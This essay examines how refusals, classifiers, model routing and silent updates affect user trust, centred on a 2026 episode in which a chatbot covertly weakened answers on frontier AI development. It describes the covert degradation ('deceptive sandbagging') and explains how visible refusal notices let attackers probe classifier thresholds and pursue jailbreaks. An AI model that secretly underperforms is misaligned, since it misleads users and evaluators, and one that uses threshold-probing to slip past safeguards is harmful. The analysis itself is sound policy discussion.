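# Unpredictable Safety Interventions and User Trust in Long-Term Use of AI

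## How safety interventions become unpredictable, and what calibrated trust means

Companies restrict what their AI chatbots will say, and they keep adjusting those restrictions while people use the chatbots. Someone who has talked to the same chatbot most evenings for a year might describe a bad day in much the usual words and get a shorter reply, without the usual sympathy, that suggests contacting a professional. The company may have changed something that morning, or an automatic filter may have misclassified a phrase. The difference may also be chance, in which case sending the same message again could get a sympathetic reply. The chat window looks the same in each case, so the user can't tell what happened or what to expect the next day.

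The cold answer may come from a safety intervention, which is anything a provider does to stop or soften an AI system's output for safety reasons. Examples include refusals, filters, switches to another model and retraining.

### Where a provider can intervene

Training is the deepest level of safety intervention. A language model first learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, roughly a word or a piece of a word. Developers then commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare candidate answers, a second model learns to imitate their preferences, and the developers adjust the chatbot's model towards answers that the second model scores highly. If the people comparing answers prefer a refusal to a certain kind of answer, refusals of that kind become more likely for all users. The resulting rule is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that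 determine how input becomes output, and isn't written down as text.

System instructions are much easier to change. They are text that the provider places before the conversation, and the model processes them along with what the user types. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a file of such instructions can stop a chatbot from naming the user's feelings, prohibit reassurance and require terse replies. Users reliably experience the result as cold, although the underlying model has not changed.

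A provider can also add a classifier, a separate automated system that checks conversations and flags those in risky categories such as self-harm. Classifiers typically produce a score, and the provider sets the threshold for acting on it. A lower threshold catches more dangerous messages but also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests flagged as dangerous. A flag may trigger a block, a stock message, or safety routing, in which the software sends the message to a different model that is usually more cautious or less capable. Safety routing is called a visible fallback if the interface shows that another model has answered; without that notice, the user sees only a change of manner.

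Finally, the provider can replace the model with a successor under the same name. This can change all of the model's behavior at once, including phrasing that nobody at the company considered a safety matter.

### Four sources of unpredictability

Some of the unpredictability is due to chance. Chatbots normally pick each token partly at random from the tokens to which the model assigns a high probability, so a chatbot can refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. Suppose a chatbot refuses a borderline request one time in ten. A user who makes the request three times has a 73 per cent chance of seeing no refusals. A user who sees none will reasonably conclude that the chatbot answers such questions, and a refusal on the fourth attempt will look like a new policy even though nothing has changed.

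A fixed rule can also be too complex for a user to infer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) distinguish complexity from chance when studying how people decide whether to accept an AI system's advice. They examine the error boundary, the line between the cases a system handles correctly and those it gets wrong. They imagine a hospital system that errs for older patients with high blood pressure and for younger patients with low blood pressure. A doctor would find this boundary harder to learn than if the system erred for only one of these groups, but it involves no chance. If the system erred for only 90 per cent of the younger patients with low blood pressure, the boundary would be stochastic, or partly governed by chance, and a doctor who knew the rule would still get some cases wrong.

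A system's failures can follow a fixed rule and still seem random to a person who cannot see all the features it uses. Inputs that differ for the system then look the same to the person. Bansal and colleagues express this by writing the error boundary as a function of the input x, and the person's idea of that boundary as a function of x′, the features available to the person. The same mismatch can arise between a user and a safety classifier. If the classifier's score depends on something said forty messages ago, two messages that the user regards as equivalent will get different treatment, for a consistent reason that the user cannot see.

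Safety interventions can also become unpredictable when a provider changes them over time. A user may have learned by March what a chatbot will and won't discuss, then find in April that the provider has changed the limits. The user's expectations are now wrong, and months of practice have made the user more confident in them. A silent update is a change that a provider makes to a deployed system's behaviour without telling its users.

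Concealment works differently because it removes the evidence a user would learn from. In the cycle that Bansal and colleagues model, the system recommends something, the person accepts or overrides it, and the resulting reward or loss teaches the person when to accept. A refusal gives a chatbot user similar feedback, but a hidden safeguard changes an answer without any sign of the change, and the user takes the vaguer or weaker answer for the best the system can do.

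An intervention can be disclosed but unpredictable, or hidden but predictable. A provider can publish its policy of routing conversations about suicide to a more cautious model and attach a notice to every such reply, yet users still can't tell when it will happen if the classifier catches one phrasing and misses the next. If a provider instead trains a model to leave drug doses out of every answer and tells no one, a user who asks twice will have a fair idea of how the model will respond the third time. Disclosure remedies unpredictability caused by concealment and, if it comes in time, by change. It does much less when the cause is chance or complexity, where the provider would need a steadier or simpler rule.

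### Mental models and calibrated trust

Over the year, the user in the example has built a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves and when it will fail or refuse. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez et al., 2026) reviewed 88 empirical studies and found the concept fragmented. The classic distinction is between a functional model (how the system behaves) and a structural one (how it works internally), but people also understand AI by analogy or as though it were a person. After hundreds of evenings, the user probably has a good functional model and almost no structural one, which is enough until something surprising happens and the user has to work out why.

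*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard account of trust in machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may or may not follow. For example, an operator can trust an automatic controller but not have time to switch it on.

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person relies on a system and how reliable it is. Lee and See define it by attitude instead of reliance, as the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and it leads to misuse. They cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Distrust, their term for trust that falls short of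 the automation's capabilities, leads people to leave useful automation unused, as operators in some paper mills did.

"Undertrust" is a better term here than "distrust." The psychologist John Rempel, who has studied trust between couples since the 1980s, describes distrust in his retrospective essay, *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, as the confident expectation of a bad outcome. He says a person with truly low trust has no firm expectation at all. Someone who has just received an unexplained cold reply is closer to low trust than to distrust.

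Besides the right overall level of trust, calibration involves what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When it is poor, a large drop in the system's capability produces only a small drop in trust. Trust has high functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions or modes (a user might trust the system on recipes but not on drug interactions), and high temporal specificity when it follows the system's capability from moment to moment.

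Under safety routing, calibrated trust requires a high degree of both kinds of specificity. The capability behind the chat window changes for a reply or two and then changes back, and a well-calibrated user would trust those few replies differently from the rest. Industrial operators made a similar distinction in experiments that Lee and See review, where a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar but independent controllers. But those operators could tell the controllers apart, whereas a chatbot user sees one window and one name, and without a notice cannot tell which replies to judge separately.

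The delay in recovering trust makes this worse. One analysis in the same review modelled operators' trust with a first-order differential equation, in which a fault has an immediate effect that then fades exponentially. The equation accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variance in how operators relied on the automation. If chatbot users behave at all similarly, a brief switch to another model will leave them somewhat suspicious of later replies, even when nothing is wrong with those replies.

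### Why predictability comes first

The idea that trust in machines begins with predictability comes from research on couples. In 1985, Rempel, Holmes and Zanna proposed that trust between partners develops in three stages, based first on predictability (what the partner does), then on dependability (what the partner is like), and finally on faith (the partner's motives). Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, describes how the human-factors researcher Muir applied these stages to automation in papers from 1987 and 1994. Predictability became the perceived consistency of a machine's actions in a given situation. Dependability became the extent to which operators can rely on the whole machine, and faith became the expectation that it will perform in situations where its past behaviour provides no evidence.

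The order makes sense because a person can observe acts from the first day, while judging disposition requires generalising from many acts, and faith goes beyond the evidence. Someone who cannot anticipate the acts therefore has little basis for judging disposition or having faith.

However, the order has not held up well as a claim about how trust in machines develops. Muir and Moray tested it in 1996 on operators of a simulated milk pasteurisation plant and found the reverse. Faith was the best predictor of overall trust at the start, then dependability, and finally predictability. Lee and See offer the plausible explanation that the operators had read a description of the automation's purpose but had no history with it, so they based their trust on the description. On this reading, predictability, dependability and faith are levels at which people can judge a system, with no fixed sequence.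 Jieun Lee repeated the plant experiment, first with 12 male students and then with engineering students, and found that dependability was generally the best predictor. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), by Jieun Lee, Yamani and colleagues, also reports that faith was not the best predictor. The research on couples is a weak foundation for the order as well, since Rempel now calls the 1985 study "seriously under-powered".

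According to Lee and See, the effect of a fault on trust depends as much on its predictability as on its size. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large fault that produced a constant error. Operators can work around a constant error, and people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. By the same reasoning, if a chatbot always declines to discuss medication, its users know to go elsewhere for that. A chatbot that declines only occasionally may lose more trust, even though it refuses fewer requests.

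*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT* (2025), a study of university students, found that trust in ChatGPT correlated only modestly (0.286) with how predictable students thought it was, and more strongly with how expert they thought it was. This is some evidence against giving predictability too much weight, but it concerns how much students trust ChatGPT, not how well calibrated their trust is. A student can trust ChatGPT a great deal because it seems knowledgeable and still be poorly calibrated, with no idea when it will go wrong.

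### What long use adds

A year of use most obviously gives the user evidence of how the system behaves. The user has seen it work well and act oddly across many subjects, and can notice a departure from its usual behavior that a newcomer would miss.

Long-term use also creates habits that partly undo the advantage. Lee and See describe a loop in which relying on automation lets people observe it, which builds trust. People then monitor highly trusted automation less often, so trust can keep growing even when occasional faults occur. With a chatbot, users would keep wording prompts the way that has always worked and hand over tasks without a second look. Experienced users may well understand the system best and yet be the least inclined to check it.

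People's attitudes toward a chatbot can change in different ways over time. In *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026) followed 27 young Swedes and Norwegians who used Snapchat's My AI for four weeks. Some came to find it natural to ask the chatbot questions, while others grew more critical as they noticed its limits and its advertising. None described a strong bond with it. The researchers recruited through their own networks and chose people with little experience of My AI, so the study cannot show how people respond to a year with a chatbot they chose themselves, but it is evidence against assuming that attachment simply comes with time.

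Some people do become attached, particularly to companion apps, which are chatbots designed for friendship, romance or emotional support. When the chatbot's tone changes, they wonder about its motives. Rempel collected data from couples over two years and found that changes in trust depended less on how partners behaved in a conflict than on the motives they attributed to each other. Someone who infers a motive from a chatbot's cold reply is likely to be wrong.

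Fabes and colleagues argue that a user can correctly perceive that a companion has adapted but misunderstand why. After months of conversation, the companion does respond differently, and the user infers that the relationship has changed it, as it would change a friend. In ordinary products, the conversations don't change the model's weights. The companion responds differently because the software feeds the same model stored text each time, such as past messages, extracted facts and summaries. Fabes and colleagues call a change in the underlying system constitutive and a change in the surrounding files configurative. They predict that a user who opened a second session with the same name and persona, but without the shared history, would feel that this was a different companion.

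The paper is conceptual, has no user data, and discusses adaptation to the user rather than safety measures, but its argument also applies to the cold reply. A user who took the warmth as a sign of affection can easily conclude, when it stops, that the companion is hurt or tired of the conversation. Something did change, but the cause may be a new line in the instructions or a classifier's score. It may even be a constitutive change, if the provider has retrained or replaced the model, but the provider made that change for every user, and this user's conversations had nothing to do with it. The user cannot tell whether the cause is a classifier, which rewording the message might well get past, or a company's decision, which apologising will not reverse.

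People disagree about what a provider owes such a user. Some think every intervention should be visible, so that users always know when a safeguard has altered or replaced an answer. Others think some safeguards protect people only while those trying to evade them cannot see them, so providers should be allowed to hide them or leave them unannounced. A third group puts continuity first and thinks users should be able to keep the version they know, at least long enough to adjust to the next one.

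## The case for making every intervention visible

People who want every intervention to be visible can still accept a provider refusing a request or passing it to a weaker model, as long as the user can tell when this happens. This view was widely discussed in June 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a model with several visible safeguards and one that users could not see.

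### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which documents the model's tests and safeguards, Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which the company was offering only to a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic could release Fable 5 to everyone because it had added extra classifiers. If a classifier flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95 per cent of sessions had no fallback to the older model.

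Anthropic wrote that one further safeguard would not be visible to users. It applied to requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the pipelines for a model's first stage of training or designing the chips that do the computing. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and would not fall back to another model. Anthropic soon rewrote the passage describing this safeguard, but Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, had already quoted it in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) had posted an excerpt that included Anthropic's estimate of how much traffic the safeguard would affect.

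Anthropic gave three examples of how it might do this. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, so the model answers a slightly different request from the one the user wrote. Steering vectors are sets of numbers that the software adds to the model's internal state while it produces an answer, to push it towards or away from some kind of behaviour. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains only a small set of weights, which takes little compute, and a provider can apply the adjustment to some requests only. With all of these methods, the reply still comes from Fable 5 and looks like any other.

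Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The company expected it to have little other effect on the model's behaviour.

Within hours of the launch, AI researchers, developers and policy experts were attacking the passage on social media, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) in Fortune. Anthropic kept the restriction but told reporters on Wednesday 10 June that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as with the other safeguards, and programs calling the model directly would receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic published the revised system card on 11 June and explained that it had hidden the safeguard because users can probe a visible one.

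Press accounts differ on what Anthropic had hidden. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model and that the documentation did not mention this. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also describes a switch to a less capable model. The original passage contradicts both accounts because it ruled out a switch. The passage was also itself a disclosure, contrary to Engadget's account, though few users would ever read it. The safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and distillation were visible from the first day.

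### Knowing when to go elsewhere

The simplest complaint was that people would rely on a bad answer without knowing it was bad. Goldman writes that critics expected a tool either to do what they asked or to tell them it wouldn't. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade work on machine learning without telling the user.

Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 why a large training run keeps stalling. If the model declines, the engineer loses a minute and can try another company's model or ask a colleague. If it gives deliberately second-rate advice, at about twice the price of Opus, the engineer may spend a week acting on it, and nothing about the failure will show that a safeguard was involved.

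The weakening may also have effects the provider does not intend. In Anthropic's testing, early prototypes of the safeguard made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly. Anthropic was tracking such failures as a possible sign of distress in the model, and reports that the launched version caused no increase in these signs. But a user who encountered such a failure could not have distinguished it from an ordinary bug.

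The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a decent reply to this argument in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The hidden safeguard, he says, was probably the best option for users if one counts only the quality of the answers. Because Anthropic could aim it narrowly, it would have caught fewer harmless requests than a visible one, so fewer people would have had a worse answer than Fable 5 could give. Mowshowitz still thinks hiding it was a bad mistake. The engineer's case suggests a reason, which is that a user who knows an answer is weak can limit the damage. This hardly matters for a casual question, but it matters more as the user builds more on the answer.

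### Research and evaluation

Lambert also called the policy "anti-science". Part of the complaint was about access, since the safeguard would affect people outside the largest companies who study how to build models. Hidden safeguards also make it harder to measure what a model can do, because researchers have to assume that a score reflects the model's ability, and a hidden safeguard can make that assumption false without leaving a trace in the data.

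Fable 5's refusals show how much visibility could matter. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave the model eight sets of biomedical questions and recorded refusals separately from wrong answers. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Fable 5 scored 79.7 per cent when refusals counted as errors. That put it last of four models, behind Opus 4.8 at 95.0 per cent. But 222 of its 258 misses were refusals, and it scored 96.6 per cent on the questions it answered. Without refusals, its score on the full set would lie between 79.7 per cent, if it got all the refused questions wrong, and 97.2 per cent, if it got them all right.

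If a hidden safeguard had weakened those 222 answers instead, the researchers would have had a single low score rather than a range. They would naturally have concluded that Anthropic's newest model had less medical knowledge than its predecessor.

Even when refusals ruin a measurement, making them visible lets researchers know that it failed. On RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, so its possible scores run from almost zero to almost 100 per cent. The researchers at least knew that they had learned next to nothing about its diagnostic skill. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides its questions in stories, had the same problem with a later model, Claude Fable 5.1. A content filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts, while the 14 that got through scored between 0.91 and 1.00. Because the blocks were visible, *EnigmaForge* could mark the overall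 result as a lower bound instead of ranking the model near zero.

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 88.0. Because fallbacks were visible, Anthropic could report that 20.9 per cent of Fable 5's trials had fallen back to Opus 4.8, which gave readers a likely explanation for the gap.

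The hidden safeguard targeted frontier AI development, so it would not have affected any of these tests, such as a medical exam. It could have distorted measurements of how well Fable 5 can do AI research, which are important for judging whether AI is speeding up its own development. A provider could protect some of these measurements by giving approved evaluators a version without the safeguard, but that would not help researchers who pay for the public model, as most academics do.

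Okonkwo and colleagues also unintentionally support putting the notice in the reply itself. They report, as a discrepancy, that none of their 1,945 refused requests went to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic's release documentation had led them to expect it. The system card says that automatic fallback is the default in Anthropic's apps, but that a program calling the model directly gets a refusal unless its developer opts in to fallback. Even careful researchers misunderstood a safeguard that the provider had documented, but they still counted every refusal correctly because the response to each request carried a marker.

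### Doubt about every other answer

Most users would never have triggered the hidden safeguard, but it arguably affected them anyway, because one known case makes people wonder about all the other answers. After the reversal, Lambert credited Anthropic with changing course quickly but wrote that this did not fully repair the broken trust.

Mowshowitz makes the case more fully, despite considerable sympathy for Anthropic's aims. The safeguard would have affected 0.03 per cent of queries. But Mowshowitz thinks that if 10 or 50 per cent of organisations worry about 3 per cent of their queries, the harm is far greater than that of openly downgrading 0.3 per cent of cases. These figures are illustrative. The evidence that people did worry comes from posts and essays by a vocal part of the AI community, so we can't tell from it how widely users shared that worry.

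Suppose that one answer in twenty disappoints for ordinary reasons, and that the safeguard weakens a further 0.03 per cent of answers. The safeguard would then account for roughly one disappointing answer in 170, so a typical user would be wrong to suspect it.

But the average is misleading for someone who trains models. If all the affected traffic came from organisations that together produced 0.1 per cent of the total, the safeguard would have weakened 30 per cent of their requests. If they produced 3 per cent of the total, it would have weakened 1 per cent. The engineer with the stalling training run cannot know which figure is closer to the truth. Strong doubt was therefore reasonable for work on or near AI development, and much less so for recipes or tax questions. In Lee and See's terms, a well-calibrated user would have lowered their trust only in the affected function.

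People may not keep their doubts that contained. Lambert soon imagined a model that silently manipulates a workplace it considers unsafe, while making clear that Anthropic had not done this. Mowshowitz saw many confident claims that the true rate must be well above 0.03 per cent, a figure no user could check. Some developers already had a grievance. According to Goldman, Anthropic had quietly changed Claude Code, its programming tool, earlier in 2026, and users complained that its performance had got worse.

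I think notices need to cover every intervention, because their main benefit may be that users can trust the answers without one.

 

If a provider flags every intervention, an unflagged answer is evidence that no safeguard altered it. If the provider exempts some area, unflagged answers there are no longer evidence of this, and if the area's boundaries are vague, users can't be sure about some answers outside it either. Even if the provider promises to flag everything, users have to trust it to do so. But a provider that broke this promise would be lying outright, and a single leak could expose the lie.

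### Safety and commercial advantage

Ball also questioned the motive, writing that the "secret sabotage" lent weight to the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Lambert likewise saw the safeguard as a way of entrenching Anthropic's market position. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quotes Will Brown of the startup Prime Intellect, who thought Anthropic was telling the public that it trusted nobody else to do AI research.

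Anthropic's own documents give the suspicion some support. In the original passage, Anthropic justified the safeguard by citing both the danger of speeding up developers who lack adequate protections and its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to build competing models. It still calls the original version "competitive use safeguards" in a heading of the revised system card. A spokesperson also gave Quiroz-Gutierrez a national-security reason, that Anthropic did not want foreign adversaries using Claude to optimise their own chips. All of these motives could be real, and Mowshowitz thinks it is legitimate in any case for a company not to want to help its rivals.

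Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pressed the point about power furthest, in a thread that Willison reproduces. Howard argued that if Anthropic really wanted to slow AI's improvement of itself, it would stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. The frontier would then, he claimed, stand still by definition. He said Anthropic was doing the reverse, which advances the frontier and widens the gap between Anthropic and the rest. The charge about the gap is serious, but he is wrong that the frontier would stand still by definition, because another company could use the model to build a better one.

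Howard's objection has little to do with visibility, since it also applies to the safeguard that replaced the hidden one. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

Visibility lets people check a safeguard's stated motive against the requests it actually stops. Okonkwo and colleagues ran a similar check on biomedical questions. Of the MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused, 92.3 per cent came from the part of the exam on basic science, compared with 45.1 per cent of those it answered. On RareBench, it refused nearly all cases of severe inherited metabolic disorders in children, while the few answers it gave in one group of cases were almost all about autoimmune and rheumatic diseases of adults. Diagnosing a sick child has no obvious connection with biological weapons, so the pattern suggests that the safeguard is much too broad.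 Outsiders could run a similar check on the AI-development safeguard if it were visible, and Anthropic would benefit if they found that it really was narrow.

### Update opacity

The critics of Fable 5 objected to deliberate degradation. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, the philosopher Joshua Hatherley (2025) argues that changes a provider makes in good faith can leave users in a similar position. Hatherley calls the problem update opacity, which occurs when even an expert cannot say why the current version of a system gives output *y* for input *x* when an earlier version gave *z*.

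Hatherley describes a doctor who enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and accepts its diagnosis. After an update, the system gives a different diagnosis for a patient who is identical in every relevant respect. The newer version may be better overall and still be wrong about this patient, and the doctor can't examine how it reached its diagnosis. The doctor may defer to it because they are exhausted or because they assume the latest version must be right.

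Hatherley thinks the problem is worst for people who already know a system well and feel confident in it, because an update leaves their mental model out of date. If they don't understand what changed, they will probably take longer to relearn the system and will make avoidable mistakes in the meantime.

A hidden safeguard can change how a model answers from one request to the next. Hatherley considers two hospitals that run separately updated copies of one system, so that a doctor who travels between them gets different answers to the same question. Fable 5 was in effect two such copies, one with its hidden safeguard on and one with it off. The doctor knows which hospital she is in, but Fable 5's users were not told which copy was answering.

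One objection is that this is a double standard, since human experts also change their minds without telling anyone. Hatherley replies that people can explain why their advice has changed, that small updates can drastically alter a machine's behaviour, and that one system may affect millions of decisions. The first point is less clear-cut for chatbots, which will usually answer questions about their own behaviour. But a fluent answer may not give the true cause, and Hatherley raises the same worry about software that generates explanations for other systems. A chatbot may also be unable to answer. Mowshowitz had to ask Opus 4.8 about Fable 5's system card because Fable 5 could not discuss it.

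Hatherley's argument is based on correction rather than consent, which probably makes it stronger. If the argument were that users cannot consent to changes they cannot see, a provider could reply that customers agreed to changes when they accepted its terms, and few people would want to approve every bug fix. But even a user who has agreed in advance to any change needs to know that one has happened in order to adjust to it.

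The same argument suggests that a bare notice achieves little. A doctor who knows that the system changed last night still doesn't know why it now gives a different diagnosis. Hatherley considers "update cards", which would tell users about new performance figures and newly discovered limitations, but doubts that such general information would help much with a particular patient.

### How much has to be visible

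These arguments do not require a provider to publish its thresholds. The engineer needs to know that a safeguard has acted on this request, and the evaluator needs to count how often that happens. Neither needs to know the classifier score that triggers the safeguard, which would be most useful to someone trying to stay just below it. The arguments also do not show that a safeguard is too strict. Lambert considered the visible restrictions on cybersecurity and biology frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and Ball, by Mowshowitz's account, thought them crude but basically necessary.

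Providers can't flag every reply affected by an intervention, because some interventions happen during training. Mowshowitz points out that all AI companies inhibit some outputs in ways that users cannot see, and that developers often don't know everything their training has inhibited. Software can record and report when a classifier acts, but training shapes every reply, so there is no unaffected answer to compare with. Providers can at most document what they intended the training to change. An unflagged answer is therefore evidence only that no safeguard intervened while the model was answering.

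Making a safeguard visible can also make it trigger more often. When Anthropic announced the change to Fable 5, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. A visible safeguard can also be as hard to anticipate as a hidden one. One group of cases in RareBench included three patients with Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue. Okonkwo and colleagues found that Fable 5 answered two of these cases and refused the third. The refusal was visible, but a doctor who had seen the two answers would have had no reason to expect it.

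## The case for hidden or unannounced safeguards

The best statements of the case for hiding a safeguard come from people who rejected it. Anthropic explained why it had hidden Fable 5's restriction on AI development in the same announcement that made the restriction visible. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), written the day after the launch, tries to construct a defence of the policy before criticising it, because its author had seen no Anthropic employee defend it in public. Mowshowitz did much the same. All three accept that a notice helps honest users, but it also reaches the people the provider wants to stop.

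### Why a visible safeguard may need a wider net

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding a safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A provider can target a hidden one more narrowly, and Anthropic said this let it launch quickly with very few false positives.

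Attackers can probe a safeguard by trying many requests to learn where its limits are. A notice that the safeguard has intervened makes this easy because every attempt gets a clear yes or no. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz calls such a notice an "oracle" for anyone trying to avoid the classifier. Many automated attacks depend on this kind of feedback. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, the UK's AI Security Institute had recently published one that relied on whether a classifier had flagged each attempt. If the safeguard instead makes the answer somewhat worse without notice, the attacker has to judge whether the answer was weakened, which is slow and uncertain.

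Once users can find a safety classifier's threshold, some will keep their requests just below it. The provider then has to lower the threshold to catch those requests, which also catches a lot of ordinary work. If users can't tell whether their requests cross the threshold, the provider can keep the threshold close to the requests it is actually concerned about.

Visible safeguards can be robust, but making them robust can take a lot of work and affect many requests. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch post for the models, reports that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on the company's visible classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that lets someone use a model as if it had no safeguards. However, the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic had spent months on these safeguards and had deliberately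 made them so broad that, for the time being, most requests about biology or chemistry would go to Opus 4.8.

It is less clear how well hiding a safeguard works against a capable opponent. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* compared the practice to shadowbanning, in which a social network reduces a user's reach without telling them, and thought both mainly fool people without the resources to notice. Another replied that someone who has never seen the model's best work on AI research may not recognise a weakened version. That seems plausible just after a launch, but less so once outsiders have spent months learning what the model can do.

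The post also raises the question of why, if hiding is more robust, Anthropic did not hide the safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where misuse seems more dangerous. Anthropic's explanation suggests that those safeguards were ready but the one for AI development was not, and that Anthropic hid it rather than wait for a robust visible version. If so, this is an argument for hiding a safeguard temporarily, and it weakens as the provider has more time to build a better one.

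### Three hundred requests or three thousand

At Anthropic's estimated rate of 0.03 per cent, the hidden safeguard would weaken the responses to 300 of every million requests. If a visible safeguard had to flag ten times as many requests to stay effective, it would flag 3,000. The tenfold figure is an assumption, because Anthropic's published figures are not comparable. The 0.03 per cent is a share of traffic, while the figure for visible fallbacks (fewer than 5 per cent) is a share of sessions and covers other subjects.

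Suppose also that 200 of the million requests are attempts to build a competing frontier model, and that either safeguard would catch them all. The hidden safeguard weakens the answers to 100 harmless requests. The visible one sends 2,800 harmless requests to Opus 4.8, so 93 per cent of the requests it flags are false positives.

Even plainly harmless questions can produce these false positives. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after launch. Goldman reports that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

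Still, each visible false positive may do very little harm. One user who got a fallback while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper said the work was so good that they would not have detected the switch without the notice. If dealing with a notice and a slightly weaker answer takes five minutes on average, the 2,800 users together lose about 233 hours.

With the hidden safeguard, fewer people would lose time, but the losses would be much less even. Most of the 100 people affected by false positives might lose nothing because they ignored the answer or checked it. But anyone who spent a 40-hour week acting on it, like the engineer with the stalled training run, would lose as much time as 480 people who got a notice lose combined. Six such weeks come to 240 hours, slightly more than the total time lost to the visible safeguard. On these numbers, the hidden safeguard is better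 only if fewer than six of its 100 false positives end that badly. That seems likely for casual questions, but much less likely for expensive engineering work, which this safeguard was aimed at.

The 200 people building competing models may waste weeks on poor advice if the safeguard is hidden, whereas with a notice they would know at once to try another company's model. Defenders would count that delay as a benefit, and it is probably the main thing hiding achieves beyond sparing harmless users.

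The calculation leaves out people whose requests never trigger the safeguard. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes its author's conversations, within a day of the launch, with many friends doing AI safety research. Almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the hidden safeguard, and they were very hesitant to use Fable 5 at all. With a visible safeguard, they would have been just as unsure in advance, but they could have found out by submitting a request.

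### Why Anthropic called it the wrong trade-off

Anthropic did not withdraw any of its reasoning when it reversed the policy, but it had changed its mind about how much the extra false positives mattered. It also said that users should be able to see what safeguards are in place and why.

The company didn't elaborate, but its critics suggested reasons. One was that doubt spread to other answers. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic made this worse by putting the disclosure deep in a long document. The launch post had promised to tell users about every fallback in the three areas it listed, but it did not mention AI development.

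The hidden safeguard was also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own published standards. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* cites Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave. The constitution says Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response" (deliberately performing below its ability). Anthropic had trained Claude towards this standard, then added software that plausibly made Claude violate it.

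A hidden safeguard might not stay narrow. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, complaints about false positives have helped Anthropic make its classifiers more precise over the years. Users can't complain about a false positive they can't see, so the provider loses both information and a reason to improve. The safeguard could also gradually spread to more subjects, and outsiders would notice at most that the model seemed worse. A day after the protein question triggered a visible downgrade, Understanding AI got a normal answer to it. The article does not establish why, but because the downgrade was visible, somebody could report the mistake.

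A defender can reply that the provider can look for mistakes itself. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of all traffic to Fable 5, partly so that it can find false positives, and 300 requests in a million is few enough for staff to read a good share of them. This would catch obvious errors but would help less with borderline cases, such as a question about a training run that could come from a rival company or a student. The user could have told the reviewer which it was, but doesn't know that an explanation is needed.

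### Hiding from adversaries and hiding from users

The policy analyst Samuel Hammond distinguishes between hiding a safeguard from adversaries and hiding it from ordinary users. The distinction is appealing because banks, for example, do not publish their fraud detection rules, and few customers feel deceived.

But a safeguard can be hidden from adversaries alone only if the classifier can identify them. *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* describes Fable 5 as sabotaging its own performance when it classifies a prompt as possibly competing with Anthropic. A guess about the request triggers the safeguard, and a student and a rival company can send the same request, so hiding the safeguard from the rival also hides it from the student. The bank's case is different because a customer whose card it blocks by mistake finds out at the till.

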